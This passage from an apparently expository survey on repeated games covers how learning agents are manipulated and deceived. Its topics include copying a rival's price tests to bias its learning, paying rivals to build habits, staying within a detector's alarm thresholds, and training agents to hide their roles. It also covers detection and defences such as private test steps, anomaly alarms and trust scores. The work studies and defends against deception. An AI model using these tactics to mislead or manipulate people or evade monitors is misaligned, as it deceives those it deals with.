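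The employer's best fixed share is zero. The worker then makes a low effort and earns nothing, while the employer earns 1. To get a medium effort, the employer would have to offer a share of 50% and would keep 0.9. To get a high effort, it would have to offer 75% and would keep 0.75. A worker with vanishing swap regret therefore ends up with nothing.

Now suppose the worker follows the leader. The employer pays just over 75% for 600 rounds and nothing for the next 300:

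| Rounds | Worker's effort | Employer earns per round | Worker earns per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–600 | High | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 601–900 | Medium | 1.8 | −0.4 |
| Whole game | | 1.1 | 0.5 |

The employer pays well for 600 rounds, building up records that still favour medium effort for 300 rounds after the pay stops. No other plan would earn the employer more than exploiting the worker in this way. But because of the 600 well-paid rounds, the worker also does better than if it could not be fooled.

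A manipulable rule is still not a good default, because the learner in the Up and Down game gets nothing for being exploited. But a designer who knows something about likely opponents can start with the safe menu and add outcomes that might tempt a particular opponent into a deal that suits both. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that a rule with vanishing regret whose menu has finitely many corners is Pareto-optimal if and only if the outcomes on its menu that are worst for the learner are the same as those on the safe menu. The designer therefore has to check that the additions leave these worst outcomes unchanged.

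*Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) extends this to a learner that knows how likely each set of opponent payoffs is. It shows how to efficiently construct the rule with the best long-run average payoff among those with vanishing regret. In the standards game, the first firm would still get 1 with this rule, because the second firm can already get its favourite outcome from the safe menu.

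### Can such a learner cooperate?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a non-manipulable learner, like any learner with vanishing regret, eventually defects in almost every round. Defecting works well against an opponent that always cooperates, but a designer who expects patient, self-interested partners has good reason to accept some regret in this game.

The standards game allows more cooperation. If both firms' swap regret vanishes, the long-run pattern of play approaches a *correlated equilibrium*, in which a mediator could privately recommend an action to each player and neither would gain by ignoring it. Alternating between A and B together is one such equilibrium, because each firm always does best by matching the other's choice.

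*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* proves that two players can reach any equilibrium of this kind using learning rules that keep their regret guarantees against other opponents. The two firms could program their learners to alternate, and to switch to Blum and Mansour's construction if the other firm stops alternating. Each firm would average 2 while both alternated. The second firm could still do better by always playing B, since the first firm's fallback would then learn to match it. The fallback protects the first firm from further manipulation but doesn't punish the second firm for breaking the agreement.

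Outsiders may benefit when learners cannot cooperate. For example, two sellers that both minimise swap regret cannot keep prices high through threats and rewards. Hartline describes proposals for regulators to check that pricing algorithms have low swap regret. Even then, a seller that commits to a high price can lead a rival to raise its own, because the rival's best response may also be a fairly high price.

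## When the other player tampers with feedback or payoffs

A learner with vanishing swap regret is safe from an opponent that varies its strategy over time, provided the learner judges the value of its own actions correctly. But a learner that sees only its own payoffs has to try different actions and compare the results. An opponent that knows what the learner is about to try can distort this comparison without falsifying any of the payoffs the learner sees. An opponent can also pay to change the actual payoffs of the learner's actions.

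### Copying a rival's price tests

Tang, Javed and colleagues (2024), in *Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking*, show how the first kind of manipulation works between two firms that set prices. Each unit costs either firm 30 to make, and customers buy 100 units in total. They prefer the first firm's product, but the second firm sells 5 units for every 1 by which its price is lower. If the prices are $x_1$ and $x_2$, the profits are

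$$\pi_1=\bigl(100-5(x_1-x_2)\bigr)(x_1-30),\qquad \pi_2=5(x_1-x_2)(x_2-30)$$

Neither firm knows these formulas. Each moves its price slightly up and down in a regular wave and checks whether its profit rises or falls with the wave. It then shifts its average price in the more profitable direction. The waves have different frequencies, so the effect of one firm's wave on the other's results averages out over time. The prices settle near the Nash equilibrium of 43.3 and 36.7, where the firms earn 889 and 222.

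Now suppose the second firm discovers the frequency of the first firm's wave and adds a copy of it, *c* times as large, to its own price. If *c* is 0.79, the second firm charges 0.79 more whenever the first tests a price 1 higher. At the equilibrium prices, the first firm then loses only about one sale in this test and its profit rises by 52. Without the copying, it would lose 5 sales and its profit would fall by 5. When it tests a price 1 lower, its rival's price falls too, and its profit drops by 54. The first firm therefore concludes that it should charge more.

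Its tests are supposed to measure the effect of its own price on its profit. They now measure

$$\frac{\partial\pi_1}{\partial x_1}+c\,\frac{\partial\pi_1}{\partial x_2}$$

The second term is the effect of the rival's price, which the first firm mistakes for an effect of its own.

### Where the deceived firm ends up

The firms stop adjusting when this sum is zero and the second firm cannot gain by changing its own price. Tang and colleagues call a stable point of this kind a *deceptive Nash equilibrium*. In many cases, it is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of a different game, the one the victim seems to be playing. The outcome in the price game depends on *c*:

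| Size of the copy (*c*) | First firm's price | Second firm's price | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.3 | 36.7 | 889 | 222 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 40 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 0.79 | 58.3 | 44.1 | 828 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 70 | 50 | 0 | 2,000 |

The second firm can set *c* without calculating it. It chooses a target profit, raises *c* slowly while its profit is below the target, and lowers *c* if its profit goes above. With a target of 1,000, *c* settles at 0.79.

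The victim also gains as long as *c* is below 0.75, and it gains most when *c* is 0.5. The second firm's best response to any lasting price rise is to raise its own price by half as much. When *c* is 0.5, the first firm's tests therefore happen to measure its rival's eventual reaction correctly, and the first firm sets the price that a leader would choose. When *c* is larger, the tests overstate this reaction and the first firm charges too much.

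Customers pay for these gains. Tang and colleagues also let both firms copy each other's tests, with target profits of 1,200 and 1,800, and both reach their targets at prices of about 70 and 56. Although each firm is deceiving the other, the result looks much like a price-fixing agreement.

### When the deception is stable

The proof that play settles at a deceptive equilibrium requires the original game to have a single equilibrium that honest learners would reach. The prices must also settle when *c* is held at its final value, which in this market requires *c* to be below 1.5. Near the target, raising *c* must increase the second firm's profit, or the firm's corrections would push it further from the target. The second firm must change *c* slowly compared with the firms' price adjustments, and the tests must be small and fast. Even then, the guarantee covers only play that starts close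 enough to the deceptive equilibrium.

In theory, the second firm can reach any positive profit in this market, though a higher target requires play to start closer to the intended outcome. However, the formulas only make sense up to a profit of 2,000, where the first firm sells nothing. Any higher target would require the first firm to sell a negative amount. Other games also have limits. In one two-player example, deception can lower the deceiver's cost from 0.5 to almost −4.83, but aiming lower than that may make play unstable.

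### Random tests and partial leaks

Anyone who knows the frequency of a regular wave can easily copy it. Many learners choose their test steps at random instead. Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda (2026), in *The Deceptive Bandit Problem*, show that random steps are also vulnerable if information about them leaks.

In each round, every player adds a random step of length *r* to its planned action and sees only its own cost. It multiplies the cost by the direction of the step, divides by *r*, and averages over many rounds to estimate how its cost changes with its action. The deceiver receives a signal related to the victim's current step, multiplies it by *cr*, and adds the result to its own action. If $J_1$ is the victim's cost, the victim's estimate is on average

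$$\nabla_1J_1+c\,\Gamma^{\top}\nabla_2J_1+\text{an error that shrinks with }r$$

The gradients $\nabla_1J_1$ and $\nabla_2J_1$ are the rates at which the victim's cost changes with its own action and with the deceiver's. The matrix Γ measures how closely the leaked signal follows the victim's step on average, and is zero if the two are unrelated. The middle term doesn't contain *r*, because the deceiver's added step is proportional to *r* and the victim then divides by *r*. Reducing *r* therefore reduces the ordinary error but not the bias caused by deception.

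The deception can work even when the leak is noisy and intermittent. In a simulated example, two players divide their demand between two shared resources, and using a resource costs more when the other player uses it too. The deceiver gets a noisy reading of the victim's step in 75% of rounds, with *c* set at 0.8. When the victim tries using more of a resource, the deceiver tends to use more of it too, so the resource looks more crowded than it normally is. The victim cuts its use of the first resource from 0.67 to 0.48 and of the second from 2 to 1.44. The deceiver's long-run cost falls by about 1.15, and the victim's rises by about 0.77.

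A sufficient condition for a unique and stable deceptive equilibrium is

$$\gamma-|c|\,L_{12}\,\lVert\Gamma\rVert>0$$

Here γ measures how strongly the original game pulls play towards its equilibrium, and $L_{12}$ limits how quickly $\nabla_2J_1$ can change. In the example, both are 1 and the leak has strength 0.75, so the left side is 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.4. A larger *c* can move the equilibrium further, but it reduces this margin and makes the deceiver's results less precise.

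Deception can benefit the deceiver only if each player's cost depends on the other's action. Otherwise, either copying the victim's steps would not bias the victim's estimate, or the deceiver would gain nothing by changing the victim's action. When a further condition linking the two effects also holds, some small value of *c*, positive or negative, will lower the deceiver's cost. Deceived players approach their equilibrium at the same rate as honest ones, up to a constant factor, so the victim is unlikely to notice the deception from the speed of learning.

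### Keeping test steps private

The best defence is to make sure that nothing the other player sees before it acts is related to the current test step. Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda simulated three ways of doing this in the resource example:

- The deceiver sees each step one round late.
- The victim tosses a private coin after the leak and reverses the step half the time.
- The victim draws a new step after the leak.

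All three defences brought play back close to the honest equilibrium. The evidence is limited because it comes from one simulated game in which the deceiver did not try to get around them. Reversing or redrawing a step works only if the change stays secret, but the deceiver's signal could be a noisy reading of the action actually played. The delay also deals with this problem, since each new step is independent of the old ones. Firms could create such a delay by submitting sealed prices that take effect simultaneously.

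The 2024 analysis suggests two further defences, which Tang and colleagues did not test against a deceiver that tries to defeat them. A learner that uses a regular wave could keep the wave's starting point secret. If the deceiver's copy is out of step by an angle θ, its effect is multiplied by cos θ. An error of 60° halves the effect, but only an error of exactly 90° or 270° removes it, so a fixed secret starting point is weak protection. Changing the starting point often and at random should work better, because the effect would average out to zero.

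The game's designer could also choose payoffs that make copying useless. This happens when the deceiver's action has no effect on the victim's payoff wherever the victim is playing a best response. In one example, adding a small term to the victim's costs that depends only on the deceiver's action achieves this without moving the equilibrium. However, no choice of demand or cost figures makes the price game immune.

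### Paying rivals to change their choices

Another way to steer a learner is to change its real payoffs. Mahesh and colleagues study this in three-player *polymatrix games*, in which each player plays a separate two-player game with each of the others and receives the sum of the payoffs. One player, the manipulator, can change what its two rivals earn from playing against it, but not what they earn from each other. In every round, it pays for each rival an amount equal to the largest change it has made to any single payoff in that rival's table, so a fine costs it as much as a reward of the same size.

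The method needs only mild assumptions about how the rivals learn. If one action is best in every round, a *consistent* player eventually chooses it almost all the time. A *persistent* player, such as one using follow the leader, also does this when an action gradually takes the lead in total payoff and then keeps it. The strongest assumption is that a player has vanishing regret.

In a *dominance-solvable policy*, the manipulator repeats one action and sets payments that give each rival a clear best response. One version makes the action the manipulator wants from each rival best whatever the other rival does, which works on any consistent player. Another version, which can be cheaper, does this only for the first rival. The second rival's action becomes best once the first has settled down, so the second rival must be persistent. For each combination of actions, a linear program can find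 the cheapest payments that work. The policy wins if the manipulator, after paying, earns at least as much as each rival.

These payments can be tiny. The *social distancing game* uses the same twelve-position circle as the lemonade stand game, and each player still earns the sum of its distances from the other two. The manipulator always stands at 12 o'clock. It pays each rival 0.1 for standing at 6 o'clock and fines it 0.1 for standing anywhere else. The payments only have to break ties, because 6 o'clock was already one of each rival's best positions. A rival that moves away from it loses at least as much distance from the manipulator as it can gain from the other rival. Both rivals end up at 6 o'clock and earn 6.1 each, while the manipulator earns 11.8 after paying 0.2 per round.

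Such small incentives can take a long time to work. In simulations of 100 rounds against two fast learners, payments raised the manipulator's average winning margin from 2.59 to 5.35. Against one fast and one slow learner, the manipulator won 79% of games with payments and 77.7% without.

Payments can even be wasted. Mahesh and colleagues also simulated a three-player game related to the standards game, in which friends choose an event and each has a different favourite. The manipulator won every game by insisting on its favourite, by an average of about 2.9. When it also paid the others, who would have followed anyway, it still won every game, but by only about 1.8.

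### Overtaking one rival at a time

Beating both rivals at once may be too expensive for the manipulator. A *batch-coordination policy* splits the game into halves and uses different payments in each. Suppose the manipulator earns 7 per round throughout, while its rivals earn 3 and 9 in the first half and 9 and 3 in the second. The manipulator trails one rival in each half but wins overall, because each rival averages 6.

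Mahesh and colleagues claim that this works against any players with vanishing regret, but their proof assumes that the rivals respond to the second set of payments as readily as to the first. Exponential weights does not, even though its regret vanishes. As in the Up and Down attack, it may need the whole second half to outweigh the payoff totals from the first. The manipulator would need to make larger payments in the second half or face rivals that forget old results.

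### Payments that make everyone better off

Paying a rival learner manipulates it but doesn't necessarily deceive it. The manipulator can announce the payments, so that the learner knows what each action is worth. This may even help the manipulator, because the learner doesn't have to discover the payments by trial and error. The payments become deceptive if the manipulator uses them to build a habit and then stops paying, knowing the learner will take a long time to adjust.

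Payments can also raise the players' total payoff. In the three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each pair plays the two-player game from earlier, so each player earns 2 in total if all three defect.

Suppose the manipulator always defects but changes what its rivals earn from their games with it. A rival that cooperates now gets 1.6 instead of 0, and one that defects gets −0.5 instead of 1. Each rival then does best by cooperating, whatever the other rival does. The manipulator earns 5 from each rival, minus the 3.2 in total that it spends on changing their payoffs.

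| | All defect, no payments | With payments | All cooperate, no payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulator | 2 | 6.8 | 6 |
| Each rival | 2 | 4.6 | 6 |
| Total | 6 | 16 | 18 |

All three players are better off than under mutual defection. Compared with full cooperation, the manipulator gets more and its rivals get less, but full cooperation would be hard to sustain among learners that minimise regret.

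The manipulator can also aim to maximize the worst-off player's payoff. In the social distancing game, it can pay its rivals to stand at 5 and 7 o'clock, which leaves each of the three players with about 8. The total is 24, the same as when both rivals stand at 6 o'clock, so here the payments only change how the players share it.

The same method can do a lot of harm if the manipulator wants to hold its rivals down. In the game of the three friends, meeting at the manipulator's favourite event would normally give it 6 and the others 3 each. By threatening heavy fines for going elsewhere, the manipulator can get the others to attend even if they receive little more than 1 each. But making the threats reduces its own payoff by almost 5, so it also ends up with little more than 1. It doesn't lose to either rival, but the total payoff falls from 12 to just over 3.

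### What a targeted learner can do

A learner that only wants a high payoff has little reason to refuse the payments in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If it wants to finish first, it should also consider the manipulator's gain, because accepting raises a rival's payoff by 2.6 but the manipulator's by 4.8.

Whatever its goal, a learner should record payments separately from the game's ordinary payoffs. If the payments stop, it can then immediately recalculate what each action is worth, without waiting for old averages to change. A non-manipulable learning rule does not prevent influence through payments, because the manipulator's strategy stays fixed and the learner is playing the best response to it.

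The two rivals in the social distancing game could protect themselves by cooperating. If one stands at 3 o'clock and the other at 9, each earns 8.9 after the fine, compared with 6.1 if both follow the payments. But a rival that moves to 6 o'clock while the other stays put earns 9.1 and leaves the other with 5.9. The manipulator has in effect put its rivals in a Prisoner's Dilemma with each other. Learners that minimise regret will follow the payments, while a pair that reciprocates cooperation, as tit-for-tat does, could keep cooperating. Moving gains a rival only 0.2 per round, so the other could also prevent it by paying that rival slightly more than 0.2 to stay.

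A learner facing a player that copies its tests needs to measure the effect of its own actions correctly. If it can see the other player's actions, it can check whether they move with its private test steps, or include them in its estimate so that it doesn't mistake their effect for its own. In the price game, the first firm would then see that its rival charges more every time it tests a higher price. If the firm can see only its own profit, it has to rely on keeping its tests secret.

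## Recognising a deceiver and deciding how to respond

A learner can also judge a partner by its record. Suppose two firms make a new agreement every round. Honest partners break 5% of their agreements by accident, deceivers break 30%, and one partner in ten is a deceiver. After *b* breaches in *n* rounds, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the partner is a deceiver:

$$\text{odds}=\frac{0.1}{0.9}\times\left(\frac{0.30}{0.05}\right)^{b}\times\left(\frac{0.70}{0.95}\right)^{n-b}$$

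Each breach multiplies the odds by 6, and each kept agreement multiplies them by about 0.74. After ten rounds, the probabilities are:

| Breaches in ten rounds | Probability that the partner is a deceiver |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 74% |
| 4 | 96% |

A patient deceiver keeps every agreement until a round with a large stake. After ten rounds, the learner puts the probability of deceit at 0.5%, just as the partner is about to break an agreement. This estimate is too low because it assumes that every deceiver breaks 30% of its agreements from the start.

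If half of all deceivers wait before they deceive, a clean record leaves an 8.7% probability that the partner is a deceiver. The probability that the partner is a patient deceiver rises from 5% to 8.5%, because 40% of honest partners would have slipped at least once by then. But a patient deceiver can fake an accident 5% of the time, which makes its record look exactly like an honest partner's.

So the learner also needs to limit how much it can lose in any one round. Suppose it would gain 1 from an honest partner in the next round. If the probability of deceit is 0.5%, the risk is worth taking as long as the learner could lose no more than about 190 to a deceiver. If the probability is 8.7%, that limit falls to about 10. The learner cannot check which probability is right before the deceiver strikes.

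A safer rule is never to risk more in one round than the partnership has already gained. After ten rounds worth 1 each, the learner risks at most 10, so a betrayal leaves it no worse off than if the two had never met. Small stakes also make betrayal less tempting. If the partner gains 1 per round from cooperation and values each round 10% less than the one before, it loses 9 in future gains when the relationship ends. The partner then benefits from betrayal only if it brings in more than 9 extra.

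### Why a shallower reasoner cannot represent a deeper one

The patient deceiver succeeded because the learner's hypotheses did not include it. In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) argue that learners who reason about other minds to a limited depth always have a gap like this in their hypotheses. A level −1 player does not model other players. A level 0 player assumes that everyone else is at level −1 and tries to work out what they want. A level 1 player assumes that others are at level 0, so it can predict what they will believe about it and choose its moves to change those beliefs.

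A level 0 learner has no hypothesis in which the other player is trying to influence its beliefs. Bayes' rule only divides probability among the hypotheses the learner already has, so it attributes a level 1 deceiver's moves to whichever simple type fits them best. Reasoning one level higher helps against this deceiver, but the learner then has the same problem with a level 2 player. It cannot cover every level, because it would need a complete model of players who have a complete model of it.

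*AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise places a deceiver one level of reasoning above its target. It cites behavioural research suggesting that people mostly reason to one or two levels. A detector should therefore consider both what the other player believes and what that player wants the detector to believe.

### An alarm for players outside the model

Alon and colleagues' method, aleph-IPOMDP, lets a learner notice deception without understanding it. It adds an alarm and a fallback strategy to the interactive partially observable Markov decision process (IPOMDP), a standard model of a player that keeps probabilities over the other players' types, updates them after every move and plans ahead.

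The main test is a 12-round ultimatum game. In each round, a sender has 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a multiple of 0.1. If the receiver rejects the offer, neither gets anything. The level 0 receiver considers three types of sender. One makes random offers. The other two start low and raise their offers when the receiver rejects them, one up to 0.9 and the other only up to 0.5. Rejecting low offers makes sense against these two but doesn't change what a random sender offers, so a receiver that thinks it faces a random sender accepts everything.

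A level 1 sender takes advantage of this by opening with a generous offer, which a bargainer would hardly ever make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then makes very low offers, which do not change the receiver's mind because a random sender is equally likely to make any offer. In Alon and colleagues' simulations, deceptive senders kept 40–70% more than the receiver expected.

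Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses with one another but does not check whether even the best of them is plausible. The alarm adds this check by running two tests on every type in each round:

1. The first test compares the other player's actions with those the type would produce. If the type chooses independently in each round, the learner compares how often each action has occurred with how often it should have. If the type's choices depend on earlier rounds, the learner simulates many sequences of play and compresses each one with gzip, a common file-compression program. A sequence that compresses unusually well or badly probably did not come from this type.
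2. The second test compares the learner's total reward with the totals it gets in simulated games against the type.

For independent choices, a type θ passes the first test if every action *a* satisfies

$$\bigl|\hat F(a)-F_\theta(a)\bigr|\leq\delta\,F_\theta(a)$$

where $\hat F(a)$ is the observed frequency, $F_\theta(a)$ is the expected one and δ sets the tolerance. A type that fails either test in any round is out for the rest of the game. Once every type is out, the learner stops relying on its beliefs and switches to the fallback.

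Suppose the sender offers 0.8 once and then 0.1 eleven times, and the receiver accepts every offer. The receiver gets 1.9 in total, while a random sender would give it 6 on average. A random sender would give this little only about once in 20,000 games, so the reward test would expose the trick well before the end.

The receiver's fallback in this game is *grim trigger*, or permanent punishment, which here means rejecting all further offers. The threat works because the deceiver can simulate the receiver and predict what would set off the alarm.

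### How well the alarm worked

With one pair of settings, the ratio of the sender's total to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. Deceptive senders still posed as random, but they had to vary their offers and give more. Under most settings, the sender who was unwilling to offer more than 0.5 refused to deal, because avoiding the alarm required more generous offers than it would make.

The ratio may overstate the method's benefit to the receiver, since a smaller gap does not mean higher earnings. Both players earn nothing after the alarm, and some settings cut the receiver's earnings from the more flexible sender by more than half. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome may be fairer but less lucrative. They found no settings that were best against every sender.

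False alarms are a serious problem. In the reported results, the reward test accepts only totals between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the simulated totals. As the paper describes the test, a random sender would fail it about 60% of the time in any round, and one failure is final. The receiver then rejects offers from a harmless sender who will never respond to the punishment.

The method did better in a zero-sum game, where the fallback was the maximin strategy. The row player knows which of two payoff tables is in use, and the column player has to guess from the row player's moves. A level 1 row player can bluff a level 0 column player into losing 4 in a round, but a level 2 column player recognises the bluff and wins 2 per round. The alarm lets the level 1 player notice that its opponent is behaving strangely and switch to its maximin strategy, which in this game means playing honestly.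 Both players then get 0.

The alarm can also go off because a partner is unusually generous, the learner's model is slightly wrong, or the other player reasons less deeply than the learner assumed. A deceiver that knows the alarm's settings can stay just within them to avoid setting it off. The alarm also comes too late against a deceiver that behaves perfectly until it commits one large betrayal, so the limit on stakes is still necessary.

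### Learning to hide a role

Alon and colleagues' deceivers plan their lies with an explicit model of the victim. Other researchers have trained programs to deceive through practice. An early example is *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022). In their game, four blue players try to rescue a general by dragging him to the edge of a map, which takes at least two of them. One red player tries to find and shoot the general, and one green player harvests trees. The blue players do not know who is on their side. They can see only five tiles and cannot talk, so they have to judge the others by their movements and shots.

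The red player received a bonus for misleading observers, a method that Aitchison and colleagues call *Bayesian belief manipulation*. The bonus applies the Bayesian calculation from the observer's side. For an action *a*, it is −log ρ, where

$$\rho=\frac{\pi_{*}(a)}{\sum_z\pi_z(a)\,P(z)}$$

Here $\pi_z(a)$ is the probability that a player with role *z* would take the action, $\pi_*$ is the same probability for the deceiver's true role, and $P(z)$ is the probability the observer assigns to each role. The deceiver has to estimate all of these from what it thinks the observer has seen.

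Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a player is red. If a red player would take an action 40% of the time and any other player 10% of the time, ρ is 2.5, the observer's suspicion rises to 50%, and the bonus is −0.92. If the 40% and 10% are swapped, suspicion falls to 6% and the bonus is 1.22. The deceiver incurs no penalty for an action that nobody could interpret as red, or for failing to fool anyone when everyone already knows its role.

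Aitchison and colleagues trained four sets of players with the bonus and four without. The blue players gave each player's true role an average probability of 0.617 against deceptive red players and 0.707 against red players without the bonus. They would have scored 0.659 by ignoring behaviour and using only the number of players in each role. Aitchison and colleagues conclude that watching deceptive players was worse than not watching. But the margins of error are about 0.08 and 0.07, so both results are compatible with 0.659.

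Deception raised red's average score from −8.71 to −7.21 on a scale from −10 to 10, so red still lost most games. Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive. The green player learned to deceive even though it received no bonus, possibly because red players posing as green made blue players hostile to anyone who looked green.

More recent work has used language models to judge behaviour. In *Readable Minds* (2026), poker-playing agents with a memory wrote descriptions of their opponents. Only 55.4% of 56 labels were right about the direction in which the opponent's play differed from the norm, which is not significantly better than chance. Yet agents' own play changed around the time they first labelled an opponent, by about twice as much as the play of agents without memory changed around arbitrary points. Agents may therefore be acting on suspicions that are little better than guesses.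 *Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs* (2026) notes that earlier tests of deception detection mostly used social games with explicit rules, which makes it harder to know how detectors would perform elsewhere.

### Following a robber who takes detours

*Learning Deceptive Strategies in Adversarial Settings* (Mareddy and Maity, 2025) describes a game in which a robber crosses a 7 × 7 grid towards one of several exits. A police officer sees every step but does not know which exit the robber has chosen, and sends one unit of reinforcements to an exit after each step. The robber wants as few units as possible at his chosen exit when he arrives. He can mislead the officer with a detour, but each extra step lets the officer send another unit.

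Both players learned by trial and error. The robber lost reward for taking longer and for units at the true exit. The officer gained reward for choosing the exit the robber had just moved towards. If the robber's step took it closer to several exits, the officer earned the reward by choosing the one with the lowest sum of remaining distance and units already there.

The table shows the percentage of units that the officer sent to the wrong exits:

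| Setting | Random officer, trained robber | Trained officer, trained robber | Trained officer, robber taking the shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two exits | 38.9 | 28.6 | 28.6 |
| Two exits, obstacles | 63.6 | 28.6 | 32.0 |
| Four exits | 64.3 | 44.4 | 57.1 |
| Four exits, obstacles | 80.3 | 78.2 | 57.1 |
| Exits that change each game | 60.1 | 40.3 | 53.1 |
| Changing exits, obstacles | 70.3 | 72.3 | 52.8 |

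The trained officer did barely better than a random officer against the trained robber in one of the two hardest settings and slightly worse in the other, although Mareddy and Maity describe it as robust in all six. The evidence that the robber learned to deceive is also weak. The trained robber misled the trained officer more than a robber taking the shortest path did in only those two settings, where the shortest-path robber often hit an obstacle and ended the game early.

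The percentages also leave out the length of the walk. If 50% of the units go to the wrong exits during a 10-step walk, the robber meets 5 at the true exit. If 60% go to the wrong exits during a 20-step walk, he meets 8, even though the deception looks more successful.

With two exits, an officer trained on a single layout sent 53.6% of its units to the wrong exit, worse than choosing at random. An officer trained without the extra rewards sent 46.6%. An officer using a strategy calculated from game theory sent 26% when facing the trained robber, slightly better than the fully trained officer, but such a strategy was available only for the simplest setting.

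### Trust that falls faster than it rises

A learner that has no detailed model of its partner can keep a simple trust score. In *Trust Dynamics in Strategic Coopetition* (Pant and Yu, 2025), trust rises at a rate of about 0.10 when a partner cooperates and falls at about 0.30 when it breaks its word. The difference is based on research showing that people tend to lose trust faster than they gain it.

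Suppose each kept agreement closes 10% of the gap to full trust, and each breach removes 30% of current trust. In this simplified version of Pant and Yu's model, trust in an honest partner who accidentally breaks 5% of agreements averages 0.86 over many rounds, and trust in a deceiver who breaks 30% averages 0.44. If trust rose and fell at the same rate, the averages would be 0.95 and 0.70. The unequal rates therefore separate the two kinds of partner more clearly, but honest partners get less trust than their record deserves.

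They do not stop a patient deceiver. Trust starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.83 after ten clean rounds. One betrayal then lowers it to 0.58, and the deceiver needs nine clean rounds to win it back.

Pant and Yu add a second score for damage to a partner's reputation, which limits how far trust can recover. In the 2026 version of *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, each serious breach adds about 60% of the remaining possible damage, and the accumulated damage fades by about 3% per round. At these rates, an honest partner with a 5% accident rate would carry about half the maximum damage on average, because the next accident usually comes before the damage from the last one has faded. Where accidents are common, a designer should make each breach add much less damage, make damage fade much faster, or both.

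Pant and Yu tested their model with 78,125 combinations of settings and found that trust typically fell three times as fast as it rose. This mainly confirms that the model behaves as designed. When they compared it with the history of the alliance between the carmakers Renault and Nissan, it matched 49 of 60 points, but a single case cannot show that these rates suit other partnerships. They also report a median recovery of 111% after 35 rounds of cooperation, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that lasting damage keeps relationships from returning to their earlier state.

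### What to do after an alarm

Some false alarms are unavoidable. If the learner raises an alarm after three breaches in a block of ten rounds, it catches 62% of ordinary deceivers in the first block and wrongly accuses about 1% of honest partners. Honest partners outnumber deceivers nine to one, so about one in seven of these alarms is false. Over 100 rounds, the learner would wrongly accuse 11% of honest partners at least once, or more than 99% if it raised an alarm after a single breach.

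Suppose the firms in the standards game have been alternating between A and B for an average payoff of 2 each, and the first firm wrongly concludes that the second is a deceiver. It could switch to its maximin strategy by choosing A a quarter of the time. This guarantees it 0.75, but the second firm can earn 2.25 by always choosing B, more than it got by cooperating. To punish the second firm, the first has to choose A three-quarters of the time, which limits the second firm to 0.75. The first firm then gets 2.25 if the second chooses A and 0.25 if the second chooses B.

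In a two-player zero-sum game, the same strategy protects the player and punishes its opponent. In a coopetitive game, a designer may have to choose between the two. The table shows the most that each response could cost the first firm over the next 100 rounds if the alarm is false:

| Response | Second firm's payoff per round | First firm's largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Retreat to the maximin strategy | up to 2.25 | 125 |
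| Punish for four rounds, then cooperate again | 0.75 during the punishment | 7 |
| Punish for ever | 0.75 | 175 |
| Exclude the partner and replace it after five rounds | 0 without a new partner | 10 |
| Exclude the partner and find no replacement | 0 without a new partner | 200 |

A short punishment is usually the best response to a small breach. If the second firm can gain 2 by breaking the agreement, a two-round punishment would deter it, because the firm would lose 2.5. If the first firm notices only half the breaches, the punishment has to last four rounds. The first firm should also announce the punishment, as a learner using learning tit-for-tat does. Alon and colleagues suggest giving a warning first if the players can communicate. They also suggest replacing the all-or-nothing alarm with a level of confidence, so that the learner can respond more mildly to weak evidence.

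Permanent punishment is a stronger deterrent, and it does no harm unless someone triggers it. But with a 5% accident rate, an honest partner will eventually trigger it by accident. The threat is reasonable only if breaches are almost never accidental, or if the learner can make its alarm very hard to trigger by mistake.

Exclusion makes sense when other partners are easy to find. In the opening example, a stranger has a 10% chance of being a deceiver. A partner with one breach in ten rounds has a 4% chance, so replacing it would be a mistake. A partner with two breaches is more likely than a stranger to be a deceiver. This comparison assumes that deceivers don't wait before deceiving. Exclusion achieves little if the deceiver can come back under another name.

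None of these responses can make up for a very large betrayal. If the second firm gained 100 from one breach, the first would have to punish it for more than 80 rounds to cancel the gain, and a deceiver who left right after the breach would escape the punishment.

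## Handling false promises and lies in negotiation

So far, most deceivers have misled learners through their actions. When players can talk, they can also lie about what they will do or what they want. Economists call talk *cheap talk* when it binds nobody and has no direct effect on payoffs. A learner is easy to exploit if it believes all cheap talk, but if it ignores all of it, it misses true information that even a selfish rival may have good reason to share.

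### When cheap talk is credible

Suppose the second firm in the standards game announces that it will choose A in the coming round. The first firm can believe this promise because the second firm has no reason to break it or to make it falsely. If the first firm believes the promise and chooses A, the second firm does best by also choosing A, which gives it 1, while B gives it 0. If the second firm meant to choose B, it would want the first firm to choose B as well, and a false promise of A would leave it with 0 instead of 3.

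A promise to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives no information about what the player will do. Each player gains from the other's cooperation whether or not it plans to cooperate itself, so honest and dishonest players would make the same promise. Cheap talk is credible only if the speaker would not gain from having a lie believed.

Promises about later rounds are less reliable, even in the standards game. Suppose the firms have agreed to alternate and it is the second firm's turn to accept A. It can announce B instead, as credibly as it could have promised A, and the first firm's best response is to choose B too. If both firms announce at once, each will probably name its own favourite, leaving them again without an agreed standard.

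The credibility of a claim about payoffs depends on who else might make it. If a second firm says it can use only standard B, the first firm learns nothing as long as flexible firms would also gain by saying so. A report-contingent commitment can remove that gain, but talk alone cannot. If the first firm instead knows that the second can use only one standard, but not whether it is A or B, it can believe the claim, because a lie would cause a mismatch and the second firm would earn nothing.

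Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, give a formula for the temptation to break a promise. If *p* is the set of actions that the players have announced, player *i*'s temptation is

$$\Gamma_i=\max_{a}u_i(a,p_{-i})-u_i(p)$$

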